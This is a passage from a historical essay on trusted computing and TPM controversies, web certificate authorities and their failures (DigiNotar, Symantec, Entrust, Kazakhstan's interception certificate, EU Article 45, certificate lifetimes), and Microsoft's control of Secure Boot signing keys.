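Anderson also asked who would decide which systems were approved. The alliance's first specification led him to think a central hierarchy of certificate authorities would. Microsoft then said there would be no central authority, and that each seller of programs or films would set its own conditions. Anderson thought this could be worse for small competitors, because a Linux company would need approval from many film and music companies in several countries and could no longer sue a single central authority.

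Anderson's FAQ also discussed censorship. If programs check every file against a downloaded blacklist, a court that can add to the list can make a document unreadable everywhere. He expected courts to use this power first against child pornography and then in libel and copyright cases, and dictators to use it against dissidents.

In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman gave the technology a lasting nickname, "treacherous computing". Stallman founded the free-software movement, which holds that users should be able to study and change the programs they run. He argued that software companies could use keys that the computer kept secret from its owner to decide which other programs could run and which files those programs could open. He thought it was pointless for buyers to check whether the terms were reasonable before accepting them, because the company could change them over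 the internet once buyers depended on the program. He feared that free operating systems might become impossible to install. He also called for organised resistance, since each user alone would find it easier to give in.

Schoen, writing for EFF in 2003, was more sympathetic to the engineers. He thought isolated memory, protected input and output, sealed storage and attestation could each improve security. He also corrected other critics who said the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved software, pointing out that there is no security reason to ban any program if programs cannot interfere with one another.

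Schoen objected to attestation, which he called the "linchpin" of DRM, because it would work equally well against competitors. His example was Samba, free software that lets a Linux computer act as a Windows file server. Its developers had worked out Microsoft's protocol by studying it. If Windows PCs required attestation from servers, they could reject Samba no matter how well it imitated the protocol.

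He therefore proposed Owner Override, which would let owners order false attestations about their own machines. He argued that companies would lose little by it. A company owns the PCs its employees use and would hold the credentials needed for an override, so it could still check what software those PCs ran. He also worried that chip makers might build the hardware incorrectly or add a hidden way to leak secrets, and Owner Override does not address either problem.

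### IBM's and Microsoft's replies

Safford was answering an earlier version of Anderson's text, and he spoke for himself, not for IBM. He accused the critics of confusing the TPM, Palladium and DRM. He wrote that the TPM only responds to requests and cannot start or stop a program, and that the specification contained no lists of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers. He was right about this. Anderson had written that the chip "takes charge" when a PC starts. Anderson's August 2003 revision called it a passive component, though he attributed the difference to a change in the design.

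Safford also argued that the TPM was badly suited to DRM because it was not built to withstand physical attack by the owner. IBM's version sat on a small board that the owner could unplug. Safford considered DRM "stupid" and did not defend Palladium. He pointed out that Microsoft's patents might let the company keep Linux from using the new hardware.

Microsoft replied that the nexus would run alongside Windows, that it could not block any existing program, and that users would decide whether to switch it on. The company said it was firmly opposed to building "policing functions" into PCs, and promised to publish the source code of the trusted parts for review. It acknowledged that someone could write a program that refused to run without a signed licence, and that DRM could use the new protections. But it argued that users would stay in control because no policy would apply without their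 approval.

By this point the two sides mostly agreed on what the technology could do but disagreed about whether customers could refuse it. According to eWeek's *Microsoft to Get More Control of the PC?*, Biddle said that customers would not adopt the system "if they smell a whiff of lock-in". That is a good answer for a company deciding what to buy, but not for Anderson's law firm, whose clients have already decided for it.

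### The Hollings bill

In March 2002 Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, which would have banned the sale of digital media devices, a term broad enough to cover PCs, unless they included copy protection that met a federal standard. Device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on the standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission would have written it.

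Anderson called the TPM the "Fritz chip" after the senator. The nickname overstated the connection, because the bill did not specify TPMs and Intel opposed a government-imposed design. Microsoft also contrasted its plan with proposals that would require monitoring systems in every machine. The bill never came to a vote, so PC makers could still leave out TPMs and their customers could still ignore them.

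### Opt-in chips and anonymous attestation

Most manufacturers shipped the TPM switched off. To use it, the owner had to enable it in the PC's firmware settings and set an owner password. In *Trusted Computing Best Practices* (2005), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier complained that the Trusted Computing Group was applying its best-practice principles only to hardware and delaying the equivalent for software. He suspected that Microsoft wanted to exempt its next version of Windows, but said somebody still needed to investigate.

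The endorsement key had the same flaw as Intel's serial number, because anyone who saw it could recognise the machine again. The alliance's first remedy was a "privacy CA", a certificate authority that would check the endorsement key once and then certify as many fresh keys as the user wanted. Websites would see only the fresh keys. But the authority could link them all, and a court order or a break-in could expose the links.

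Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of Hewlett-Packard devised a better method, Direct Anonymous Attestation, which the Trusted Computing Group added to version 1.2 of the TPM. The chip generates a secret number. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks the chip's endorsement key and signs the secret without seeing it. The chip can then prove to any website that it holds a signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature, and even the issuer cannot tell which chip produced the proof.

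Complete anonymity would have created a new problem. A thief who extracted the secret from one chip could imitate a genuine TPM on any number of computers, and nobody could tell. Each proof therefore also contains a pseudonym, which the chip calculates from its secret and a base number. In a toy version, the chip raises the base to the power of its secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23:

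- If the secret is 6 and a bank uses the base 2, then 2⁶ = 64, and the pseudonym is 18.
- If a shop uses the base 3, then 3⁶ = 729, and the pseudonym is 16.

The bank and the shop cannot tell that 18 and 16 belong to the same machine. In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a workable way to calculate the secret from the pseudonym. The bank sees 18 at every visit, so it would notice if one "chip" logged in from a thousand places in a day. If the thief publishes the secret 6, every site can calculate the matching pseudonym and block it. If a service does not need to recognise returning visitors, the chip can use a new random base each time.

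This answered the privacy complaint well but did not address Schoen's, because the method hides which machine is attesting but still accurately reports what software it runs.

### From Palladium to BitLocker

Microsoft demonstrated the nexus in May 2003 and gave developers a preview that October. It planned to include the system in Longhorn, the version of Windows later released as Vista. In March 2004 an analyst's note, *Appendix A, Next-Generation Secure Computing Base* (Cherry, 2004), described customer demand as uncertain. Two months later, *Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* (Rooney, 2004) reported that the project was dead. Microsoft spent much of the following day at its hardware conference denying the report.

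Microsoft admitted that it was redesigning the system. *WinHEC* (Evers, 2004) reported that neither business customers nor software makers wanted to rewrite their programs. In *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* (Fisher, 2004), the product manager, Mario Juarez, acknowledged the problem: "We initially required a lot of application rewrite."

In April 2005 Microsoft postponed most of the plan. A company manager told IT World Canada that the rest "may ultimately be implemented over time". Schoen (2005) attended that year's conference and reported that Longhorn would not support remote attestation. The isolated kernel and the protected paths were gone too. Microsoft kept one feature, Secure Startup, and released it as BitLocker in the Enterprise and Ultimate editions of Vista. Sanders (2005) reported in *Longhorn security gets its teeth kicked out* that many PCs Microsoft called "Longhorn ready"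 lacked the hardware even for this feature.

BitLocker encrypts the disk and protects the key with the TPM's sealed storage, so a thief cannot read the files by starting the laptop with another operating system or by moving the disk to another computer. The owner keeps a recovery key and can copy the files anywhere. Schoen accepted that this was not like DRM, since it placed no new restrictions on people entitled to the data.

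### The predictions in 2007

Some of the critics' forecasts had dates, while others described only what might happen if the technology spread.

| Prediction | Critic | Position at the end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2008, the cost of switching trusted computing off may be intolerable | Anderson | Wrong. Ordinary programs and websites worked without a TPM |
| Protected files will tie firms to Microsoft Office | Anderson | Not on any large scale. Office could restrict documents, but most files stayed readable in other programs |
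| Authorities will use the system to delete or block documents on people's computers | Anderson and Stallman | Did not happen through trusted computing |
| Free operating systems may not run on the new PCs | Stallman | Wrong. Linux ran on PCs with TPMs and had included drivers for them since 2005 |
| Services could use attestation to shut out competing software | Schoen | Untested on PCs, because Vista did not support it |
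| People with tools and patience will defeat the early hardware | Anderson | Right, in the laboratory |

The last prediction came true in 2007, when Bernhard Kauer of the Dresden University of Technology showed that an attacker could use a piece of wire to reset some TPMs while the PC kept running, then feed the chip a false record of a clean start. Safford had always said that the TPM would not withstand such attacks. Owners had no reason to try them, since hardly anyone used the TPM to enforce rules on owners.

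The critics predicted what companies would want better than how they would get it. Without using the TPM, the 64-bit editions of Vista refused to load drivers that lacked a recognised signature, and Vista also had new software protections for high-definition films. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles using only its ordinary control over the device. Stallman himself concluded in 2015 that the TPM had been "a total failure" as a platform for DRM and was not dangerous, but that other hardware locks on phones and televisions were as bad as he had expected.

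### Protest or cost?

The critics' forecasts might have failed because their criticism helped stop Palladium. Biddle wrote in 2008 that the public's negative perception of Palladium had done the most to end the project. He had led it and may have preferred that explanation to a fault in the design. Microsoft's spokespeople blamed the need to rewrite programs, but they also had a reason not to credit the company's opponents. Fried (2005), in *Microsoft: 'Trusted Windows' still coming, trust us*, reported that some of the early fears had eased by then and that worries about cost and hardware had forced the latest change.

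The parts Microsoft dropped are better evidence of its reasons than either side's account. If protest had decided the matter, Microsoft could have removed attestation and kept the isolated memory and protected keyboard, which Schoen had praised. It dropped those too, and they were the parts that needed new processors, new graphics hardware and rewritten programs. BitLocker worked with a chip already on sale and with unmodified programs. Losing the nexus also made attestation much less useful, because a signed statement would now have to cover the whole of Windows, and nobody had the reference values for that.

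Cost and incompatibility therefore probably account for most of the retreat. Few customers owned the hardware, so software makers had little reason to rewrite programs for it, and without those programs customers had little reason to buy it. Protest probably gave cautious buyers another reason to wait, as Biddle's remark about lock-in suggests, but nobody measured the effect. The protest had a clearer effect on Microsoft's commitments. Anderson wrote that early developers of the standard had expected blacklists to disable documents from unlicensed copies of software, and that Microsoft ruled this out only after the public outcry.

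Manufacturers kept fitting the TPM to business laptops despite the protests and the cost. It was useful there for disk encryption, and every version 1.2 chip could also perform attestation. In 2005 Schoen warned of a "smooth upgrade path" from a harmless use like disk encryption to software that restricts the computer's owner. In 2021 Microsoft required a TPM for Windows 11.

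## Web certificates and the governments that tried to use them, 1995 to 2026

Most TPMs went unused, but another security technology of the 1990s spread to nearly every computer. Netscape built encryption into its web browser in the mid-1990s so that people would be willing to type card numbers into web pages. A shopper could still have an encrypted connection to a thief, so the shop also had to present a certificate, which the browser accepted only if its signature led back to an authority on Netscape's list. VeriSign, founded in 1995, sold many of the early certificates.

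For years most sites used certificates only on their login and payment pages. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US and its allies in 2013, technology companies pushed to encrypt all web traffic. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began giving certificates away in 2015. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser started labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure", so even a site that sold nothing needed a certificate to avoid putting off visitors.

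The list of authorities still had a weakness from the shopping era. Any authority on it could sign a certificate for any website, so a Dutch authority that mostly served notaries could sign one for Google, and browsers everywhere would accept it. Choosing a careful authority did not protect Google from a careless one. If a browser accepts 100 authorities, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year is 63%.

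### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. The security firm Fox-IT found that the intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012, *Black Tulip*). The certificate servers were in a physically secure room, but they all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*).

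DigiNotar noticed the rogue certificates on 19 July. It revoked those it could find and told neither the public nor the browser makers, but it missed one that covered all of Google's subdomains. In August somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by corrupting the records that translate site names into network addresses. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since many users can share one address.

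Chrome exposed the attack because it had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, a protection few other sites had. An Iranian user saw Chrome's warning and asked about it on a Google forum.

Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not be sure it had found them all. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same machines. Since nobody could list all the bad certificates, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. The Dutch state took over its operations on 3 September. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request, so that official sites could replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

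The intruder had left a message that also turned up after a break-in that March at Comodo, another certificate authority. Browser makers continued to trust Comodo, which had reported the incident quickly and knew which nine certificates were false. But Comodo was also much larger, and removing it would have broken far more websites.

### Why revocation failed

ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) describes two ways a browser could check whether a certificate had been revoked. The browser could download an authority's list of revoked certificates, or ask the authority's server about one certificate using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If browsers refused to connect whenever the server did not answer, one authority's broken server would take all its customers' sites offline. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* reported that all the major browsers instead carried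 on by default as if the certificate were good.

That made the check useless in the case it was meant for, because someone who can intercept a customer's connection to a bank can usually block the query to the authority too. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, wrote on his blog ImperialViolet (2012) that such checks were like "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks also took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and they revealed to the authority which sites people visited.

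Another fault in DigiNotar's server was that it returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of, as the standard then allowed, and the intruder had left some certificates out of the records. The checks therefore protected nobody from the false Google certificate until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August, although Fox-IT later used the server's log of the checks to count the victims. On 1 September DigiNotar set the server to return "revoked" for any certificate missing from its records.

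Revocation lists work better if the browser has them before an attack begins. Google sends Chrome a short list of the most important revocations, and in 2025 Firefox began using a compressed list of nearly all of them. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, as it had announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (2024). The cryptography writer Ristić agreed with the decision in *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025), because the service was making nobody more secure.

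### Publishing every certificate

Google could have caught DigiNotar's false certificate weeks earlier if it had known the certificate existed. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed that authorities publish every certificate they issue in logs that anyone can read. It works as follows:

1. The authority sends a log a draft of the certificate, marked so that browsers will not accept it.
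2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The authority puts timestamps from two or more logs into the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the timestamps and refuses to connect if they are missing or invalid.
5. The log adds the certificate to its records and signs a new hash that summarises everything in it.
6. Site owners, or companies they hire, search the logs for certificates they did not order.

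The summary hash keeps the operator from quietly deleting or altering an entry. The log hashes certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value is left. The toy hash from the TPM example (multiply by 37, add, keep the last three digits) can illustrate this. Suppose four certificates have the hashes 214, 305, 623 and 118:

- The first pair gives 37 × 214 + 305 = 8,223, or 223.
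- The second pair gives 37 × 623 + 118 = 23,169, or 169.
- Together they give 37 × 223 + 169 = 8,420, so the log's operator signs 420.

To prove that certificate 623 is in the log, the operator supplies only 118 and 223, and anyone can repeat the last two calculations to get 420. In a log of a billion certificates, a proof needs about 30 hashes. If four more certificates with a combined value of 506 arrive, the new summary must be 37 × 420 + 506 = 16,046, or 046. With a real hash, an operator who had changed an old certificate could not produce a valid link between the two summaries. Some proposals for AI chips use these logs as a model.

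The logs reveal a false certificate but do not prevent it, and the owner of a small site may never check them. The browser also accepts the promise in step 2 without verifying it, which is why it requires more than one log. Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing the rule once they are 70 days out of date, according to agwa.name, the blog of Andrew Ayer, who runs a log-monitoring service.

Certificate authorities did not have to take part until browsers refused unlogged certificates. Google started with a mild penalty. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome stopped specially displaying the company's name for unlogged "extended validation" certificates in January 2015. These are an expensive type for which authorities check the company's identity. Chrome then required logging for all new certificates issued after April 2018. Firefox followed in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025,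 *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

### Symantec and Entrust

The logs soon helped expose unauthorised certificates from one of the largest authorities. In September 2015 Google found that Symantec, which had bought VeriSign's certificate business, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google had found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec then found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

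In January 2017 Ayer reported more suspicious certificates. Google wrote in March that the number in question had grown during the investigation from 127 to at least 30,000, and that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Symantec called Google's account "exaggerated and misleading", according to CIO Dive. It said that only the 127 were faulty and that they had harmed no consumers.

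Symantec had issued over 30% of the certificates valid in early 2015, so Google could not treat it like DigiNotar. Google first proposed to shorten the lifetime that Chrome would accept for Symantec's certificates, in steps, from 33 months to nine. Website owners protested on the public mailing list that Google was punishing innocent bystanders. After months of debate, Google changed the method and the dates in response, but it still decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set the final schedule, under which Chrome would reject the oldest certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, a competitor, for $950 million.

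Entrust's removal in 2024 was quicker and gentler. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust's chief executive replied that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. That may well have been true, but Google was objecting to Entrust's competence, and its complaint did not depend on an attack.

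Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates logged by 11 November 2024 until they expired, but rejected any logged later. Chrome could enforce this cutoff because the timestamps came from the logs. An authority writes the issue date in its own certificates and can backdate them, as the Chinese authority WoSign had done. Website owners had four and a half months' notice and could change suppliers at their next renewal. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in early 2025.

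### What made it work, and who gained

Commercial infrastructure had gained a working system of governance, with published rules, public evidence and penalties that browser makers imposed. Browser makers could credibly threaten to remove a certificate authority from their trusted lists, mainly because websites could replace its certificates with another authority's, often for free. They could also change their lists through routine updates, and none of them depended on income from certificate sales. The system still took a long time to build. A participant in the reforms wrote on the blog Unmitigated Risk that the reforms "were not inevitable" and had needed sustained work by institutions.

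The browser makers gained the most power. Certificate authorities are locked in to Chrome because no website will buy a certificate that Chrome's users cannot use, whereas websites can switch authorities. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) reserves decisions to Google's "sole discretion". The policy will limit each authority to two root certificates from September 2027 and remove roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. DigiCert set 12 November 2026 as the date for moving its customers to newer roots to meet the two-root limit.

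The rules now also affect uses other than browsing. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* explains that Chrome's policy requires roots on its list to serve only websites, so companies that used the same authorities to identify their own machines or sign e-mail have to find other arrangements. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it sets rules for its competitors. Publishing the evidence makes favouritism harder, but no independent body hears appeals.

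Governments had to comply too. In 2018 a US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, warned officials that Chrome would show errors on federal intranet sites if their new certificates came from the government's own certificate authority but were not in the logs.

This is only partly a control function by the definition used here. It binds authorities and websites, but the owner of a PC can usually add any authority to the machine's list of trusted ones. Companies do this to run private authorities or inspect employees' traffic, and Google let them restore trust in Entrust the same way. Kazakhstan tried to use the same option on its whole population.

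### Kazakhstan

In late 2015 Kazakhstan's main telecoms company announced that customers would have to install a "national security certificate" from January 2016. Once a phone or PC trusts a root certificate like this one, whoever controls it can intercept the user's connection to any website by signing a false certificate for that site, then read the traffic and pass it on. The company soon withdrew the notice. The government also asked Mozilla to include its root certificate in Firefox, without success.

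Internet providers in Kazakhstan's capital began telling customers to install the government's certificate in July 2019. Researchers including J. Alex Halderman, who had also studied Sony BMG's discs, detected interception of connections to at least 37 domains, including Google, Facebook and Russian social networks. They found it on only a small part of the country's network. The government stopped the interception on 7 August and described it as a test.

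Two weeks later Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked Kazakhstan's certificate, even on devices whose owners had installed it. When Kazakhstan tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, the three companies and Microsoft blocked that one too. In both cases the browser makers did enforce their own rule on device owners. Their justification was that those owners were under pressure to accept surveillance, but they would have the same technical power if their justification were worse.

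Kazakhstan's government had already stopped its 2019 interception when the browsers refused its certificate, so their refusal cannot explain why the interception ended. The refusal probably made a permanent system less attractive, because the state would have had to persuade people to give up every major browser. The government could still block whole websites, which doesn't require a certificate.

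### Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions led Western certificate authorities to revoke or stop renewing certificates for some Russian banks and other organisations. In March the Russian digital ministry set up its own root certificate authority and offered free certificates to organisations that had lost theirs. Yandex, the country's largest search company, accepted the root in its browser, which had many users in Russia. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge did not include it.

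Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, began moving its sites to the new certificates that autumn and told customers to use a Russian browser or install the root certificate themselves. Unlike Kazakhstan's certificate, the root had a plausible purpose apart from surveillance, and customers who needed online banking had a good reason to install it. But installing it also lets whoever holds the root's key impersonate any other website to those customers. Yandex said its browser would limit the danger by accepting the certificates only for sites on a published list. People who installed the root for use in other browsers did not get that protection.

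Sanctions had turned ordinary certificate sales into a means of pressure, and Russia responded by creating its own certificate authority. Hardly anyone abroad accepts its root certificate, but the authority kept domestic services running. It also put some Russian users beyond the reach of the Western browser makers' rules.

### Article 45

The European Union used legislation. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation created "qualified" website certificates, which name the legal entity behind a site and are issued by authorities that national supervisors approve. Browser makers largely ignored the scheme, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing verified company names in the address bar because studies found that users did not notice them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a revised Article 45 that would require browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the legal entity's name.

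Supporters argued that consumers should be able to see who runs a website, and that a few companies, most of them American, should not decide which European certificate authorities could do business. Approved authorities already had to pass audits and accept legal liability, so supporters saw a second approval by Google or Apple as private regulation.

Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers objected that browsers would lose the power to refuse a certificate authority. Any member state could approve an authority, and browsers would have to accept it for every site, including sites in other countries. A state could then intercept traffic as Kazakhstan had tried to do. The draft also barred browser makers from imposing extra requirements, which might include Certificate Transparency. Supporters replied, correctly, that nothing in the text authorised interception, but the researchers were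 concerned about whether anyone could stop it quickly. DigiNotar weakened the case for relying on supervision, because the Dutch system had accredited it to issue qualified certificates for electronic signatures.

Regulation 2024/1183, in force since May 2024, kept the duty to recognise the certificates and display the names, and the bar on further mandatory requirements. It added two concessions:

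- An introductory recital, which guides interpretation but is not itself a rule, states that browser makers remain free to secure domains and encrypt traffic with the technology they think best.
- Article 45a lets a browser maker act against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. It must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the authority's status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the measure.

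A browser maker could therefore respond at once to a breach like DigiNotar's. Removing a certificate authority like Entrust, for years of poor compliance without a known breach, would be harder to fit within Article 45a. The effect of the duty to recognise qualified certificates depends largely on how browsers carry it out. A European technical standard allows a site to use an ordinary certificate for the encrypted connection and a separate qualified certificate for the company's name. Browser makers could then display the name and keep their own rules for the connection, and a rogue qualified certificate would not be enough to intercept traffic.

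### From 398 days to 47

Browser makers have come to use expiry as a substitute for revocation, because a browser can check an expiry date without contacting anyone. They gained power over certificate authorities in the process. *Ballot 193* (2017) of the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body where authorities and browser makers set common rules, limited certificates to 825 days. Authorities voted down a further cut in 2019. Apple then announced that from September 2020 Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and the other browser makers followed.

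By the next vote, the authorities had stopped opposing shorter certificate lifetimes. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which Apple proposed, passed with 25 authorities in favour, five abstaining and none against. All four browser makers voted for it. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, noted that Google had earlier promoted a limit of 90 days.

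| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Certificates needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

The 200-day limit is in effect in December 2026, although some older 398-day certificates will remain valid until April 2027. By 2029, an authority's check that a customer controls a domain will also have to be no more than ten days old when a certificate is issued, down from 398 days. The ballot's sponsors acknowledged that revocation services "do not adequately protect" users. A key stolen at a random point in a certificate's life remains useful for an average of 199 days if the certificate lasts 398 days, but about 24 days if it lasts 47.

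Few organisations can replace certificates eight times a year by hand, so most will have to automate renewal. They will also depend more on their certificate authority's cooperation. If sanctions cut a bank off from its authority the day after renewal, and the authority did not revoke the certificate, the bank once had 13 months to find another. From 2029 it will have less than seven weeks. Expiry is much harder to use in PC firmware, as owners of older computers found when Microsoft's boot certificates began to expire in June 2026.

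## Secure Boot and Microsoft's signing keys, 2011 to 2026

Those certificates date from 2011, when Microsoft was preparing Windows 8. At the time, a PC's firmware started whatever program it found at the beginning of the disk. A *bootkit*, malware that installs itself there, runs before Windows and can hide from antivirus software. Kaspersky Lab, a security company, counted 4.5 million PCs infected by one bootkit, TDL-4, in the first three months of 2011. Secure Boot could block bootkits by having the firmware check a program's signature before running it. On nearly every Windows PC sold since 2012, Microsoft has decided whose signatures the firmware accepts.

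### The four key stores

Secure Boot is part of UEFI, the standard for modern PC firmware. The firmware keeps its keys in four stores, which Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes as a hierarchy:

| Store | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One key at the top of the hierarchy | The PC's manufacturer |
| Key-exchange keys (KEK) | Keys that can authorise changes to the two lists below | The manufacturer, using the platform key |
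| Allow list (db) | Certificates and hashes of programs that may start | Any holder of a key-exchange key: Microsoft, and sometimes the manufacturer |
| Deny list (dbx) | Hashes of dangerous programs, and withdrawn certificates | The same companies, though in practice Microsoft supplies the revocations |

The firmware starts a program if its signature leads back to a certificate on the allow list, unless the deny list contains the program or its certificate.

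*Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance* (Manan and van der Hoeven), Microsoft's advice to manufacturers, told them to include Microsoft's key-exchange key so that Microsoft could revoke bad programs later. Manufacturers did not need a key-exchange key of their own. The allow list normally held two Microsoft certificates, one for Windows and one for other companies' software, such as Linux loaders and the firmware on graphics cards. The guidance calls the manufacturer the "platform owner", although the buyer owns the PC. Buyers can change the stored keys and lists only through the firmware's settings menu, and only if the manufacturer has put the option there.

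### One rule for PCs and another for tablets

Microsoft spread its keys through the certification programme for Windows 8. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, every certified PC with an Intel-type (x86) processor had to come with Secure Boot switched on and had to trust Microsoft's certificate authority. It also had to let the user add other signatures to the allow list and switch Secure Boot off.

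Redmond Channel Partner (2012) quoted the detailed rule, under which only a physically present user, not a program, could switch Secure Boot off. Schoen had proposed the same safeguard against malware for Owner Override in 2003. x86 owners could therefore reject Microsoft's choice of keys, so Secure Boot was not yet a control function on their machines.

The same document reversed the rule for Windows devices with ARM processors, mostly tablets, by requiring manufacturers to make it impossible to switch off Secure Boot or add keys. Williamson (2012), in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices*, wrote for the Software Freedom Law Center that such a device would never run another operating system unless that system was signed with a preloaded key or someone found a security hole. Microsoft had turned a protection into a means of control by changing a paragraph in its certification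 rules, without needing to change the hardware.

Williamson argued that security could not explain the difference, because Microsoft required an option on x86 PCs that it banned on ARM. He suggested commercial reasons instead. Many customers wanted to install Windows 7 on new PCs, and it would not start with Secure Boot on, whereas ARM tablets had no older Windows to support. Microsoft also had about 90% of the PC market, where shutting out competitors might attract antitrust regulators, but only a tiny share of the mobile market. Williamson's argument about security is hard to rebut, but Microsoft declined to comment to Redmond Channel Partner, so its reasons remain unconfirmed.

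The locked tablets sold badly. Microsoft wrote off $900 million on its own model, the Surface RT, in 2013 and stopped making such tablets within two years. In 2016 two researchers published a testing policy that unlocked the tablets. Microsoft had signed the policy and accidentally left it on retail devices. Later Windows laptops with ARM processors have generally let owners turn off Secure Boot.

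Protest may have helped persuade Microsoft to require that PC users be able to turn off Secure Boot. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer at Red Hat, warned in September 2011 that Windows 8 PCs might refuse to start Linux, and Microsoft published the requirement that December. PCWorld later described it as a concession to angry Linux users. But Williamson noted that it closely followed the recommendations of the UEFI Forum, the industry group behind the standard, and Microsoft's Windows 7 customers also needed to be able to turn Secure Boot off.

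### Linux gets a Microsoft signature

Linux developers did not want to depend on users turning Secure Boot off. Linux Magazine's *UEFI Developments* quoted one developer who argued that people had worked hard to make Linux easy to install from a CD, and that sending users into the firmware settings would again restrict it to the technically skilled. The developers could have asked manufacturers to add their keys to the allow list, but a small Linux distribution had little hope of persuading dozens of companies.

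In 2012 Fedora, a distribution that Red Hat sponsors, chose to get a signature from Microsoft. Microsoft signs a small program called a *shim*, and the PC then starts in three steps:

1. The firmware checks the shim against Microsoft's certificate for other companies' software, and starts it.
2. The shim contains the distribution's own key, and uses it to check the distribution's bootloader.
3. The bootloader starts a kernel that the distribution has signed.

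Fedora could then update its bootloader and kernel without asking Microsoft each time. The shim also lets owners add their own keys after confirming the change at the keyboard during startup. Other distributions adopted the same method. Fedora refused to use it on the locked ARM machines. Adams (2012) explained to other developers in *Fedora ARM and SecureBoot* that Fedora did not want to support a platform where users could not run their own kernels.

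The shim made Linux easy to install on new PCs, but it also made the distributions depend on a signature from Microsoft, a competitor. To avoid giving Microsoft a reason to revoke that signature, the distributions restricted what their own users could do. For example, most distributions' kernels refuse to load unsigned drivers when Secure Boot is on. *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) says that Linux users with Secure Boot rely on Microsoft's key "knowingly or unknowingly". Some users replace Microsoft's keys with their own, but commenters on the article thought this was rare.

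This is a mild form of lock-in. The owner of an ordinary PC can stop relying on Microsoft's keys in a few minutes through the firmware menu, without losing data. A Linux distribution has more to lose, because without Microsoft's signature its installer would fail on a new PC until the user changed a firmware setting that most people have never seen.

### The off switch becomes optional

In 2015 Microsoft stopped requiring PC manufacturers to let users turn off Secure Boot. PCWorld reported that manufacturers of Windows 10 PCs could choose whether to include the option, and feared that most would leave it out. Intel had similarly let manufacturers choose whether to make its processors accept only the manufacturer's firmware, and practically all of them did.

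Nearly all PC makers kept the switch that turns Secure Boot off. Leaving it in cost them almost nothing, and some of their customers used Linux or older versions of Windows. But owners were no longer guaranteed a switch, because each manufacturer could decide whether to include one.

In 2022, Microsoft began requiring "Secured-core" PCs, a category it promotes as especially secure, to have the third-party certificate disabled by default, according to Lenovo's instructions for Linux users. Owners of these Lenovo PCs could enable it in the firmware menu. The change improved security, because a PC that only runs Windows doesn't need to trust the hundreds of other programs signed under that certificate.

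### Bootkits after 2012

The bootkits that researchers have found since Secure Boot was introduced suggest that it worked, although nobody knows how many infections it has prevented. ESPecter, which the security company ESET described in 2021, could infect a modern PC only if Secure Boot was off. In March 2023 ESET confirmed that BlackLotus, on sale in criminal forums for $5,000, could bypass Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 PC. It was the first publicly known bootkit to do so in real attacks, more than ten years after Windows 8 came out.

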